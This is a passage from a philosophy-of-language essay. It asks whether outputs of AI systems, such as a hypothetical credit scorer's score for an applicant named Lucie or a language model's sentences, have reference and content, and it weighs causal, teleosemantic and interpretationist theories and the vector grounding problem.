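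Even when all the facts about the training are known, more than one property remains a candidate. Cappelen and Dever would choose the one that gives the best results for knowledge, but that principle needs its own defence.

### The name

SmartCredit may not use names. It receives only integers, and none of them need encode the word "Lucie". Another program might attach the result to her application afterwards. Cappelen and Dever therefore begin with a theory of how people think about particular things, including things they have no name for.

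According to this theory, people keep *mental files*, each a store of information that the thinker treats as being about one thing. Someone who meets a new neighbour might start a file on him and add that he is called Tom, plays the cello and dislikes dogs. If Tom actually plays the viola, the file contains a mistake but is still about him, even if someone else fits the information better. François Recanati, a leading defender of the theory, holds that a file refers to a thing because the thinker stands in an *epistemically rewarding relation* to it. This is a relation that lets the thinker get information from the thing, such as seeing it, remembering it or hearing about it from others.

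SmartCredit can't see or remember Lucie, and it doesn't treat a set of data as being about one person the way people do. The abstracted version of the theory therefore replaces the mental file with her data record, and perception and memory with the routes by which the data reached the network. Paying a bill or posting online leaves a trace in an account, and the bank passes that trace on to SmartCredit. These routes are rewarding at least in the sense that they make the outputs more accurate. People also gain knowledge through perception and memory, and anyone who thinks only knowers can stand in Recanati's relation will reject the replacement.

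The record has causes other than Lucie. A clerk typed in parts of it, and a computer company made the machine that stores it. The encyclopedia entry *Evans, Gareth (1946–1980)* explains that Evans thought a bare causal connection isn't enough for reference. He proposed that a name refers to the *dominant source* of the information speakers associate with it. The clerk affects the record but isn't the source of its information.

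Evans illustrated the proposal with a young man, nicknamed Turnip, who leaves his Highland village to seek his fortune. About fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the few old people who remember the young man think he has come back. They call the hermit Turnip, and younger villagers pick up the name without knowing where it came from. According to Evans, the old people are still referring to the man who left. If they learned the truth, they would say that the hermit wasn't Turnip. But once they have died, "Turnip" can become the hermit's name, since nearly everything the younger villagers associate with it comes from the hermit. Evans added that if the old people had told enough vivid stories about the young man, he might still be the dominant source, and the name would still refer to him.

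Lucie can be the referent on this account even if some of her data are false. She may have overstated her income, or a clerk may have mistyped her date of birth, but the information still comes from her, so these are mistakes about her. Her file may also contain a missed payment by another customer with the same name. Lucie is still the source of most of the file, so the output is about her, but the stray payment may make it false of her, as she would want to argue if she appealed against the bank's decision.

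Evans's account is less helpful if the bank mixes up two complete records. Suppose a clerk attaches all of Marc's data to Lucie's application. Marc is now the dominant source, so the output would seem to be about him, and it may well be true of him. But the rejection letter goes to Lucie, and the name on it leads back to her through an ordinary chain of uses. In the Turnip case, Evans relied on what the old people would say if they discovered their mistake. Here the bank could equally well say "that wasn't Lucie's result" or "we got Lucie's result wrong". SmartCredit has no opinion about who it was scoring, so only the bank can provide the kind of human evidence Evans used.

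The theorist also has to say what makes a source dominant. Evans thought this depends on how much information comes from each person, how much of a life the information covers, and why the speaker is interested in the person. Suppose most of the integers come from Lucie's social media accounts, and her cousin writes all her posts. Counting integers would make the cousin the dominant source, although the bank wants to know about Lucie. If the theorist instead weights each item by its effect on the output, a single bankruptcy that belongs to another customer could outweigh everything else in the file, and the output would be about that customer. That is the wrong result, since the bankruptcy is the reason to think the bank has made a mistake about Lucie. Appealing to the bank's interest in whether to lend to Lucie gives the right result in both cases, but SmartCredit doesn't have that interest.

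There are also doubts about Evans's own theory. He thought it was easy to become able to refer to someone by name, but harder to think about a particular thing, because that required knowing which thing it was. Sainsbury (2025) argues that Evans's views about names and thought are in tension and need major modification. This affects the abstraction because mental files belong to a theory of thought. If thinking about Lucie requires knowing which person she is, it isn't enough that most of the data came from her. If using a name requires less, the theorist may not need files at all, and could rely on the name the bank attaches to the application.

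Even so, the replacement for the name keeps more of the human theory than the replacement for the predicate did. Files were meant to explain how someone can be wrong about a thing and still be thinking about it, and a data record with a dominant source can explain how the system can be wrong about Lucie and still refer to her. But it is hard to say which source is dominant, and people can usually do so only because they know why they wanted the information.

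### Attributing the property to the person

Even if SmartCredit's output contains something that refers to Lucie and something that stands for being high risk, the output might not mean that Lucie is high risk. A filing cabinet might contain a card with "Lucie" on it and a card with "high risk" behind it, but the two cards don't form a claim that could be true or false.

Scott Soames, in work separate from his account of kind terms, and Peter Hanks explain the difference by what thinkers do. A person who judges that Lucie is high risk predicates one thing of another. A proposition, the thing that is true or false, is a type of such act. Hanks compares predicating to sorting. The person puts Lucie with the high-risk people, and the judgement is true if she belongs with them. Soames treats predicating as a basic mental act, which a person might perform by seeing a ball as red. Hanks thinks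 predicating normally commits a person to the proposition, while Soames thinks a person can predicate redness of the ball without that commitment, just by imagining that it is red.

SmartCredit also sorts people, but sorting alone isn't predication. If a bent coin falls into the wrong tube of a coin-sorting machine, the machine hasn't made a false statement about the coin. An act in the ordinary sense also requires an agent who does something, usually for a reason, and SmartCredit may not be an agent. Nor could anyone have given it the ability to predicate through a baptism, because there is nothing they could point to that would show what predicating is. So Cappelen and Dever need a different replacement here from the one they used for "high risk".

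One of their examples is a sniffer wasp, trained to react to a particular smell. A trainer might release vapour from an explosive whenever the wasp feeds on sugar water, until the wasp heads for that smell wherever it finds it. Suppose the trainer then brings the wasp near two suitcases and it goes to the one on the left. The wasp has no language and presumably doesn't reflect on what it is doing. But it behaves towards that suitcase in a way that would suit a suitcase with the explosive inside, rather than just detecting a smell and a suitcase separately.

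Cappelen and Dever propose that, roughly, a state predicates a property of a thing if the state's function is to guide action towards that thing in a way that suits things with the property. This applies teleosemantics to one element of content, and a theorist can accept it without holding that function explains everything else. On this view, SmartCredit's output is a predication because it is supposed to lead the bank to treat Lucie the way it treats high-risk borrowers, by refusing the loan or charging more for it. The two cards in the cabinet have no such function, though they could acquire one if the bank started to reject everyone whose card was in front of the other.

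Cappelen and Dever consider three possible sources for this function of the output. Designers can give a thing a function, as they do with a can-opener. A state can also have a function because it helps the system persist, as a heart does in an animal. Finally, the output may have its function as part of a larger unit made up of an AI system and its users.

The choice of source affects what the wasp's state attributes to the suitcase on the left. If the trainer's purpose counts, the state attributes explosives, because she uses the wasp to find them. If the wasp's persistence counts, the state attributes food, because the wasps that survived were the ones that followed smells to food. When the suitcase contains a bomb, the state is true on the first reading and false on the second. The wasp and its trainer also form a unit that finds explosives, so here the third source gives the same result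 as the first. The two could differ if the trainer sold the wasp to someone who used it to find an unrelated chemical with the same smell, because the function within the new pair would change.

SmartCredit's designers built it to help banks avoid high-risk borrowers, and that purpose easily gives its output a suitable function. But the system may end up doing something its designers didn't intend, and nobody may have had a particular purpose for an ability that emerged in training. Something like persistence can also apply to software, since the bank keeps SmartCredit running, and perhaps buys newer versions, as long as it serves the bank well. However, the bank may care more about profit than risk. A customer who pays off every loan early is a very good risk but may generate little interest. If the bank keeps SmartCredit because it screens out such people, its output has the function of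 guiding the bank away from unprofitable customers, whatever the labels in its training data meant.

Treating the bank and SmartCredit as a pair explains how SmartCredit's output can guide action although only the bank acts, by refusing the loan. But SmartCredit may then not be what makes the claim. A ship's captain and a depth gauge also form a pair that steers clear of rocks, and one could say that the captain uses the gauge's reading to form a belief without supposing that the gauge predicates anything of the sea floor. SmartCredit could also belong to more than one pair. If a landlord started using the same scores to choose tenants, a single output could guide both how the bank treats Lucie as a borrower and how the landlord treats her as a tenant.

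Cappelen and Dever can in principle say that function only makes the output a predication, while training determines which property it attributes. But they explain predication by actions that suit a particular property, so function and training can point to different properties. If training points to high risk but the output's function is to keep out unprofitable customers, the theorist has to say which of the two determines the property. Human predication doesn't raise this problem in the same form, because a person who sorts Lucie with the high-risk borrowers also settles, in doing so, which property they are attributing to her.

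Function preserves an important feature of the act theories. The output can be wrong, as a judgement can, because a thing with a function can fail to perform it. But orders can guide action too. "Refuse Lucie" would guide the bank just as well as "Lucie is high risk", yet an order is neither true nor false. One might argue that the output is a claim because the bank can use it for several purposes, such as setting an interest rate or deciding whether to ask for a guarantor. If SmartCredit's output had only ever triggered automatic refusals, there would be less reason to call it a claim.

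Some predication doesn't guide action. "If Lucie is high risk, her brother probably is too" mentions the idea that Lucie is high risk without claiming that she is, and nobody should refuse her a loan on that basis. Soames can say that the speaker predicates without commitment, and Hanks can say that the context cancels the usual commitment. Cappelen and Dever could say that such uses depend on uses that do guide action. SmartCredit doesn't test this answer because it never produces conditionals, but any system that produces whole sentences will.

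### Copies, adjustments and revised categories

Engineers often copy and alter networks after training, and a network has no deferential intention to preserve the reference of its outputs. Cappelen and Dever use cases involving ducks and cancer to examine what else could preserve it.

Suppose a network learns to recognise ducks from labelled photographs, and an engineer copies its connections onto another computer. The copy was never trained, but it would be odd to say that its outputs are meaningless when the original's identical outputs are about ducks. The copy got its connections from the original, which got them from training on the photographs, so a causal chain links the copy to ducks. An identical network that arose by chance would have no such chain, so a follower of Kripke should say that its outputs aren't about ducks, however well it performs.

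Copying therefore keeps the connection with the samples. But people can also break such a connection, as an owner does by deciding to call an aardvark Napoleon. Suppose a toy factory installs the copied network to separate rubber ducks from rubber frogs. The network might be wrong about every rubber duck, since none of them is a duck, or it might now be sorting toys correctly. The causal chain is the same on both descriptions, but the factory's use of the network differs. A theorist who wants that use to affect the content has to add purposes to the chain.

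Suppose an engineer adjusts the weights of the duck recogniser, the strengths of its connections, so that it picks out eiders, a kind of sea duck, and ignores mallards. The screen still displays "duck". Perhaps the output now means "eider", or perhaps the network has become a duck recogniser that misses most ducks. The history of the adjustment can help decide between these readings. If the engineer trained the network on new photographs and labelled the mallards as negative cases, she gave it something like a new baptism. If she was trying to make it better at recognising eiders among other ducks and damaged it by accident, the output more plausibly still means "duck" and is often wrong.

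The theorist can't tell from the number of changed weights whether "duck" has changed its meaning. One small change might make a network ignore mallards, while many changes might leave its outputs as they were. The adjustment could also be gradual, with no particular day on which "duck" came to mean "eider". Human names can change in this way too, as "Madagascar" did when it moved from the mainland to the island without a definite moment of change. But mapmakers and sailors kept using "Madagascar" for the island, whereas the engineer may change the recogniser again next week, before any stable use develops.

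The cancer detector differs because its changes might be improvements. Suppose it starts from scans that doctors have labelled, then revises its categories as more results arrive. It now flags some growths that the doctors called harmless and passes over others that they called cancers. Its new categories may identify cancer more accurately than the doctors' labels did, or it may have started detecting something other than cancer.

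Scientists have revised human categories in a similar way while still referring to the same things. People once identified gold by features such as its yellow colour, which fool's gold shares. On Kripke's view, as deRosset describes it, scientists replaced these superficial features with better ones and discovered that pure gold contains only the element with atomic number 79. Because people had meant "gold" to name the substance, whatever it turned out to be, they could discover that some of what they had called gold wasn't gold.

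The detector has no intention to keep referring to the same disease, but the results used to revise it may partly serve the same purpose. If it learns from laboratory examinations of the growths, its new categories depend on how the cells behave, and it is reasonable to say that it has corrected the doctors. If it learns only which patients died within five years, it may leave out slow cancers and include other dangerous conditions, so its output would be closer to "likely to kill soon". A detector that learns from both kinds of result is harder to classify, especially if nobody can tell how much each contributed.

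"High risk" is harder still, because high-risk borrowers have no hidden nature that we could use to tell which revisions were corrections. A bank could adjust SmartCredit until it picked out the people whose defaults would be most costly, a possibility Cappelen and Dever also raise. SmartCredit would then pass someone with a small loan and a poor record, but might reject someone with a large loan and a good record. The bank could call this a better measure of risk or a measure of something else, and the connection with the original training data would be the same either way.

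## Starting from a general theory of content

A baptism can serve as a model for SmartCredit's training, but it doesn't explain why that sort of history should fix content. A top-down theorist addresses that question first, by asking what people can explain by saying that a state has content. Next she works out what a state must be like for those explanations to succeed, and only then checks whether people, frogs and credit-scoring programs have such states.

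Chemists treat acids in this way. They decide whether a new substance is an acid by applying a general condition, on one account that it gives up hydrogen ions, rather than by asking how much it resembles vinegar. The result can surprise them. A theory of content that worked the same way would let us test whether Lucie's 550 means something without first assuming that it does or that it doesn't.

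Top-down theorists usually start by explaining the content of internal states before that of words. A natural explanation of why "cat" is about cats is that it makes people think about cats. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that explaining the content of thoughts in the same way starts a regress. At least some states must have content that doesn't come from anyone's interpretation of them. An explanation of how they get that content would provide a condition that a machine might also meet.

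### Success and what explains it

For Shea, content serves to explain how a system behaves successfully. Suppose a rat has learned where the food is in a maze and takes another corridor when its usual one is blocked. A description of every nerve impulse and muscle contraction would account for each step, but it wouldn't bring out what the routes have in common, which is that they end at the food. Treating some of the rat's brain states as standing for places can do this, because it connects brain activity with things in the maze.

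Millikan gives the idea an evolutionary form. In her theory, a representation stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which reacts to it. Its content is the condition under which the consumer's reaction will succeed, where success means doing what led to survival and reproduction in the past. A honeybee that has found nectar, for example, returns to the hive and dances. The direction of her dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and the time she spends waggling to its distance. Two seconds of vertical waggling might send the other bees 400 metres in the direction of the sun. Such a flight helped their ancestors only when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that there is nectar there, and it is false if a gardener has just cut the flowers.

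The bees' success also depended on gravity and helped the hive survive. Millikan keeps gravity and survival out of the dance's content by looking for the least detailed explanation of why the flight prompted by this particular dance succeeded. Every dance ultimately serves the hive's survival, so survival can't distinguish one dance from another.

Shea thinks the theory works well for bee dances, alarm calls and the tail slaps beavers use to warn of danger, but he doubts that it extends to brains. Brain areas send signals back and forth, and often no separate part of the brain is the final consumer. Learning is also a problem for the theory. Someone who has learned to recognise the song of a loon, a diving bird, may be tracking loons, one particular loon or just a pattern of sound. Her evolved, general ability to find patterns in what she hears doesn't determine which.

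Shea therefore drops the consumer and allows more processes to create functions. He calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if the system produces it robustly, from varied inputs and in varied circumstances, and some process has stabilised the system's tendency to produce it. Natural selection and learning with feedback are two such processes. An outcome can also become stable because it keeps the individual alive, as when an earthworm's burrowing improves the soil it lives in. Shea also accepts a designer's intentions in place of any of these processes.

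The state must also have an *exploitable relation* to the world, which means a relation the system can make use of. Often this is a correlation. A state R carries information about a condition C if C is more likely when R occurs:

P(C | R) > P(C)

Any state correlates with many conditions. On Shea's theory, a state's content is the condition whose correlation with it directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The theory is partly inspired by a case from Dretske, in which an animal gets a peanut if it reaches to the right when a light comes on. The light produces a state in the animal's brain that correlates with the heat of the bulb, the experimenter's pressing a switch and the presence of a peanut on the right. The peanut's location directly explains why reaching to the right succeeds, so the state means that there is a peanut on the right. The explanatory relation can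 also be a *structural correspondence* instead of a correlation. For example, certain cells in a rat's brain fire in different places, and if the links between the cells match the layout of the places, the rat can use them to choose a route.

SmartCredit seems to meet these conditions fairly well. It gives suitable scores to many kinds of applicants, its training looks like learning with feedback, and its outputs correlate with failure to repay. But the feedback came from assessors' labels. If training creates the function, SmartCredit's task is arguably to match the assessors, including their prejudice against freelancers, whereas if the designers' intention creates it, the task is to find risky borrowers. Shea allows both processes, so anyone applying his theory here has to choose between them or accept that one output has two contents.

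The robustness requirement is there partly to limit which systems count as having content. Salay (2021), in *How Reductive Analyses Are Confused and How to Fix Them*, illustrates this with a thermostat, whose metal strip carries information about the temperature of the room. She says that a thermostat doesn't pursue anything in the face of obstacles, because it stops if one part breaks, and that a causal description of its parts leaves nothing out. It isn't clear that she is right, because a thermostat brings a room back to 20 degrees whether someone has opened a window or lit a fire, as its designer intended. If the thermostat does meet Shea's conditions, he can still ask whether attributing content to it explains anything that a causal description doesn't, but the answer depends largely on what counts as a better explanation.

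### The frog and the swamp

A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found nerve fibres from the frog's eye that respond to exactly such things (their paper, from 1959, is called "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain"). In a pond they are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Philosophers have argued for decades about what the state that triggers the snap represents. The candidates differ over when the frog is mistaken:

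| What moves past the frog | If the state means "small dark moving thing" | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | true | true | true |
| A lead pellet | true | false | false |
| A poisonous fly | true | true | false |
| A dark crumb of meat on a thread | true | false | true |

Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's visual cells represent flies, food or small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, nearly every small dark moving thing was a fly and nearly every fly was food, so a frog that caught one nearly always caught all three. Teleosemanticists answer that an explanation of survival can distinguish between properties that occur together. Frogs survived because what they swallowed nourished them, and its colour made no difference once it was inside. On Millikan's theory the content is therefore food, since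 that is what makes the snap succeed. Karen Neander, also a teleosemanticist, preferred something like "small dark moving thing", because the cells evolved to respond to those features and neuroscientists cite them when explaining how the frog sees. On her reading, a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly, even though the pellet doesn't nourish it. "Fly", which is probably most people's first answer, has the least support, since the cells can't tell a fly from a pellet and any other edible insect would have fed the frog just as well.

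Shea's condition also seems to favour food, or perhaps something edible at a particular place, since the tongue has to hit it. Neander disagrees with Millikan because she wants content to explain how the visual system works, while Millikan wants it to explain why snapping succeeds, not because she is mistaken about evolution. SmartCredit's output also has three candidate contents. It might stand for a certain pattern in an applicant's data (which is all the network can detect), for being high risk, or for being unprofitable (if that is why the bank keeps using it). A theorist can't use a top-down theory to choose among them until she has said what she wants content to explain.

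Because teleosemantics relies on history, it also has an odd consequence for a creature without one. In 1987, Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Nothing in him has ever helped an ancestor survive or brought him a reward, so none of his states has the kind of function teleosemantics requires, and the theory implies that he has no thoughts about anything.

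Many people find this absurd. Shea gives such intuitions little weight because he wants a theory that serves scientific explanation. The result is also less drastic on his theory than on Millikan's, because Swampman can start acquiring functions as soon as he learns from experience. But in his first few minutes, Swampman steps round a puddle just as Davidson would have, and "he saw the puddle" seems to explain both equally well. If content is for explaining behaviour, it seems strange to deny that Swampman has it. A teleosemanticist will reply that Davidson's visual system was supposed to detect puddles and could have failed, whereas nothing in Swampman was supposed to do anything, so stepping round the puddle was no more of a success than falling into it would have been.

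### Content as the best interpretation

Interpretationists treat content as a way of making sense of what someone does, and they derive the conditions for having content from what that requires. An interpretationist who considers only present behaviour and dispositions can attribute thoughts to Swampman as soon as he exists. But Davidson, also an interpretationist, held that Swampman's words mean nothing because he never learned them from the things they are supposed to be about.

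Davidson used decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. Suppose a woman is wondering whether to carry an umbrella. Let p be how probable she thinks rain is, w how much she would mind getting wet and c how much she minds carrying the umbrella. If she is rational, she takes it when

p × w > c

and leaves it at home when the product is smaller than c. Seeing her take it once reveals very little, since she may expect rain and mind it slightly, or think rain unlikely and dread it. Her other choices help to separate the two, for instance whether she accepts a bet on the weather. The interpreter assigns probabilities and preferences together, so that all her choices come out as reasonable as possible. For Davidson, being open to this kind of interpretation is a key part of what it is to have beliefs and desires at all.

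Choices alone don't rule out enough interpretations. An interpreter could say that the woman wants to get wet and believes that umbrellas attract rain. This also makes her act rational, and an ingenious interpreter could extend the story to everything else she does. Interpretationists therefore add constraints, but they disagree about which ones. Lewis's interpreter must follow a principle of charity and attribute to Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have in his place, given his experience. He must also assign meanings to Karl's sentences by reasonably simple rules.

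Daniel Dennett's test for whether something has beliefs and desires is whether treating it as having them helps predict what it will do. He calls this taking the *intentional stance* towards it. In Shea's example, someone arranges to meet a colleague at a café in Canberra in three months' time. The intentional stance lets them predict where the colleague will be at 10 a.m. on 1 July, which nobody could do in practice by tracking her physical interactions moment by moment. Dennett thinks the patterns behind such predictions exist whether or not anyone notices them. His test is much easier to pass than Davidson's. Dennett's own examples include a chess program, whose moves a player can often predict by assuming that it wants to win.

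Robert Williams, in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), combines interpretation with teleosemantics. He uses biological function to explain the most basic contents, those of perception and of intentions to move one's body. Given what a person perceives and does, the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that makes her most reasonable. Her beliefs and desires should be not only consistent but also supported by her evidence, in the case of beliefs, and sensible to have, in the case of desires. This counts against interpreting her as believing, for example, that umbrellas attract rain. Williams explains word meanings last, by conventions among people who already have thoughts.

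It is hard to attribute content to SmartCredit on most of these accounts. It never chooses between options, so Davidson's interpreter has no preferences to work out. Williams could assign it beliefs only if it had something like perception and intention. Dennett's account might still include it, because someone who assumes that SmartCredit is trying to identify bad risks can predict, without looking at a single connection, that it will give a bankrupt gambler a low score. Shea regards Dennett's view as a workable theory of content, but he also wants identifiable physical states that have contents and cause the behaviour. Salay complains that Shea assumes this requirement without arguing for it. A supporter of Dennett can agree that the physical states are real but deny that they have content as a further property.

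### Whether animals have beliefs

Philosophers tested general theories of content on non-human cases long before language models existed. In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that creatures without language have no thoughts. He discussed Norman Malcolm's example of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. At the last moment the cat swerves and runs up a maple. The dog misses this and barks up at the oak, and we would very naturally say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

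But the oak may also be the oldest tree in sight, and the same tree the cat climbed last week. A person can believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree, and it is hard to see what would make one of these the dog's belief rather than the other. Davidson also doubts that the dog can think of the oak as a tree without many general beliefs, such as that trees grow, need water and can burn, though he has no fixed list in mind. He thinks that a belief gets its content from its place among many others, and that only speech displays a pattern complex enough to show that a creature has those other beliefs.

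His main argument goes further, and it has two premises:

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. A creature has the concept of belief only if it has language.

He supports the first premise by describing surprise. If I believe there is a coin in my pocket, and I empty it and find none, I am surprised, and this involves noticing that my belief was false. He thinks that a creature that can never notice this doesn't grasp the difference between how it takes things to be and how they are, and that without grasping this difference it can't have beliefs. Language matters because two speakers who react to the same thing, and to each other's reactions, can find that they disagree about it. This gives each of them the idea of a fact that doesn't depend on either.

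Research on animals challenges both premises. In an experiment from the 1920s, the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let a monkey watch him put a piece of banana under a cup, then secretly swapped it for lettuce. The monkey lifted the cup, left the lettuce and searched around it. Davidson could say that the monkey's expectation failed without the monkey having any thought about that expectation. A later experiment by Robert Hampton (2001) is harder to dismiss. Rhesus monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, could either take a memory test for a peanut or decline it for a guaranteed but less attractive pellet. They did better on tests they chose to take than on tests Hampton made them take, which suggests that they were sensitive to whether they remembered.

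The monkeys may have been responding to some simpler sign of forgetting, so the experiment doesn't prove that they have the concept of belief. But they may not need that concept to have beliefs. The philosopher Colin Allen proposed that an animal has a concept of something if it can tell instances of it from other things, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so and get better as a result. An animal can be answerable to the facts in this way without speech. Young children are also a problem for Davidson's first premise. They often fail false-belief tests until about the age of four, but most people would say that a two-year-old who looks for her shoes under the bed believes they are there.

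We may be asking for too much precision about the oak. The difference between "the cat went up the oak" and "the cat went up the oldest tree" matters to people who talk about trees. The dog's state could have a coarser content that neither sentence captures exactly, and it could still be false, since the cat is up the maple.

### Neural networks

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025) apply teleosemantics to large language models. They start from a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about older, symbolic AI systems. A person who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find that every definition led only to more symbols. Language models compute with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but the same problem arises. If a model has received only text, it isn't obvious how its states could be about anything else.

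Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some of the states and outputs of language models have content whether or not a human interprets them. They don't claim that the models have minds or understand what they produce. Their argument concerns *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and what it is about. Researchers also use "grounding" for linking a word to an image, to other words or to an entry in a database, but these all connect one representation with another. The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

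Language models meet the first condition fairly easily. People wrote the training text in response to the world, so patterns in the text carry information about the world. The connection is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

The second condition is harder, because of how training begins. In *pre-training*, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training reduces the sum

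−Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the text is true. A model that learned only to do this might have the function of predicting words and nothing more.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's clearest case is *preference tuning*, a later stage of training. In a simplified example, judges pick the more truthful of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those they picked. Internal states that carry information about the world survive this process because the information helps the model give true answers. This gives the states the function of carrying that information, and they fail to perform it when the model gets a fact wrong. A model that often makes things up can therefore still have states with content.

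This depends on how well the judges know the subject. They reward answers they believe to be true, just as SmartCredit's assessors labelled as risky the people they believed to be risky. If all the judges share a mistake about uranium, training favours states that reproduce the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that evolution also works through imperfect tests. If the judges are usually right, they prefer the answers largely because the answers are true, much as snapping at dark specks served frogs well because flies are nutritious. This reply is weaker for subjects the judges know little about, where they mostly reward a confident tone.

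Jumbly Grindrod has objected that it would be odd if a fairly marginal stage of training determined whether a language model has content, since pre-training is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since simple animals have states with content and a system could produce impressive text without any. They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough for content in some limited domains. Predicting text is easier for a model that keeps track of what the text describes, and a model trained on records of Othello games appears to track the position on the board. They added this argument after the paper's first version, from 2023, which relied on human feedback and on what models learn from examples in a prompt.

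Under their conditions, giving a model images or a robot body may not help make its words about the world, although many people assume that one or the other is necessary. CLIP, a system that learns to match pictures with captions, probably fails the second condition because training rewards it only for correct matches. A language model that gives instructions to a robot comes no closer to meeting the conditions unless the robot's successes and failures are used to train the model.

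An untrained network whose random numbers happen to exactly match those of a fully trained model is a counterpart to Swampman, much like the duck recogniser that arose by chance. The two networks give the same answer to every question about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that only the trained model's states are about uranium, though they think a short period of further training would begin to change this. So one would have to look up the models' histories to find out which has content, because talking to them or inspecting their workings couldn't reveal it.

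In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) pursues a more ambitious kind of content. He wants to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. One aim is *thought logging*, which means recording a system's attitudes over time. He thinks this is possible for a top-down reason. If we had a complete *psychosemantics* (a theory of the physical conditions for having attitudes with particular contents), and knew a system's complete algorithmic state and the relevant facts about its surroundings, we should be able to determine what attitudes it has.

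Nobody has a complete psychosemantics, so this approach gives researchers a goal but not yet a procedure. Even a complete theory might not let them identify every attitude. Chalmers mentions the possibility that an attitude depends on whether a computation will ever halt, which no general method can determine for every program. He notes that most existing theories appeal to the information a state carries, the way the system uses that state, or both. The appeal to information corresponds to a common practice among AI researchers, who interpret a unit in a network by what activates it. Chalmers also expects research on AI systems to improve psychosemantics, so he thinks it can begin before the general theory is finished.

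His project needs more than *The Vector Grounding Problem* provides. A state can carry information about uranium, and have the function of doing so, without being a belief. Shea, too, sets aside beliefs and desires to focus on simpler states, such as those that keep a person upright as she walks. Determining whether a language model believes what it prints will probably also require constraints like those Davidson and Williams propose.

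### Whether the conditions are neutral

The top-down method was supposed to provide a test that doesn't assume its answer, but its conditions come from theories developed largely around humans and other organisms. Millikan developed hers with evolved organisms in mind, and Shea tests his against case studies from cognitive science, which mostly concern the brains of humans and other animals. Lewis's principle of charity explicitly uses humans as the standard. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that the theories they rely on were made for biological systems and that the best metasemantics for neural networks may be substantially different. A condition such as "selection must have given the state its function" might then be specific to animals rather than a general requirement for content, just as pointing is a feature of some human baptisms and not a requirement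 for naming.

The top-down theorist can answer that a condition may apply beyond the cases in which people found it. Chemists learned about acids from vinegar and lemon juice, but their theory covers other acids too. The theorist does have to justify each condition by the role that content plays. The requirement of a function meets this test quite well, because without some standard of success a state can't be wrong, and a state that can't be wrong lacks the kind of content that the 550 would need. The requirement of evolution by natural selection fails the test, because learning can also supply such a standard, and Shea accordingly dropped that requirement. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly list what any metasemantics for neural networks should do, including distinguishing content from mere correlation and explaining how error is possible.

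Shea dropped natural selection the way a bottom-up theorist would. He took a theory that fitted one group of systems, removed a detail peculiar to them and checked that the rest still explained something. But he also had a stated purpose to judge the removal by. This is an advantage, because someone who begins with baptisms may drop a detail only because machines lack it.

Theorists find it harder to agree on what a theory of content is for. Chemists have more than one theory of acids. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it can't give up hydrogen ions, but it counts as an acid on a broader definition that chemists use to explain a wider range of reactions. They can use both definitions because they agree about how the substance behaves. With content, the choice of purpose decides the disputed cases. A theorist who wants to explain success through a history of selection denies that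 Swampman's states have content, while one who wants to predict behaviour accepts that they do. Salay also points out that some scientists explain goal-directed behaviour mathematically, as the changing state of a whole system, without mentioning representations. She thinks Shea doesn't show that explanations that mention content do better than these mathematical ones, because he compares them with detailed causal explanations instead.

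A top-down theorist can accept all this and offer a conditional result, that if the purpose of content is to explain success, these systems have content. This result is still useful because it can surprise someone who accepts the condition, as the result about CLIP and robot bodies does. The choice of theory matters to Lucie because she wants to know whether her score of 550 is wrong. Dennett's test could show that treating SmartCredit as a judge of risk predicts its scores very well, including the low scores it gives to reliable freelancers. But the theorist can call those scores mistakes only by using a standard that SmartCredit can fail to meet.

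## Using human theories unaltered

When a chatbot prints "Napoleon died on Saint Helena", it uses words that people gave meanings long before it was built, whereas any meaning SmartCredit's 550 has must come from the system's own training and use. Some philosophers therefore apply existing theories of human language, unaltered, to language models. They reach opposite conclusions, each of which leads to an objection to anthropocentric abstraction. Some conclude that the models already meet the human conditions for meaning, so nobody needs to loosen those conditions. Others conclude that the models fail them, and that a theorist who loosens the conditions until the models pass may no longer be talking about meaning.

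### Words with a history

A common argument against meaning in language models starts from the fact that they learn from text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which connects those forms with something outside language. They imagine a very intelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. It might learn to use "coconut" exactly as they do, but Bender and Koller think it wouldn't know what the word means, because it couldn't connect it with coconuts. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position.

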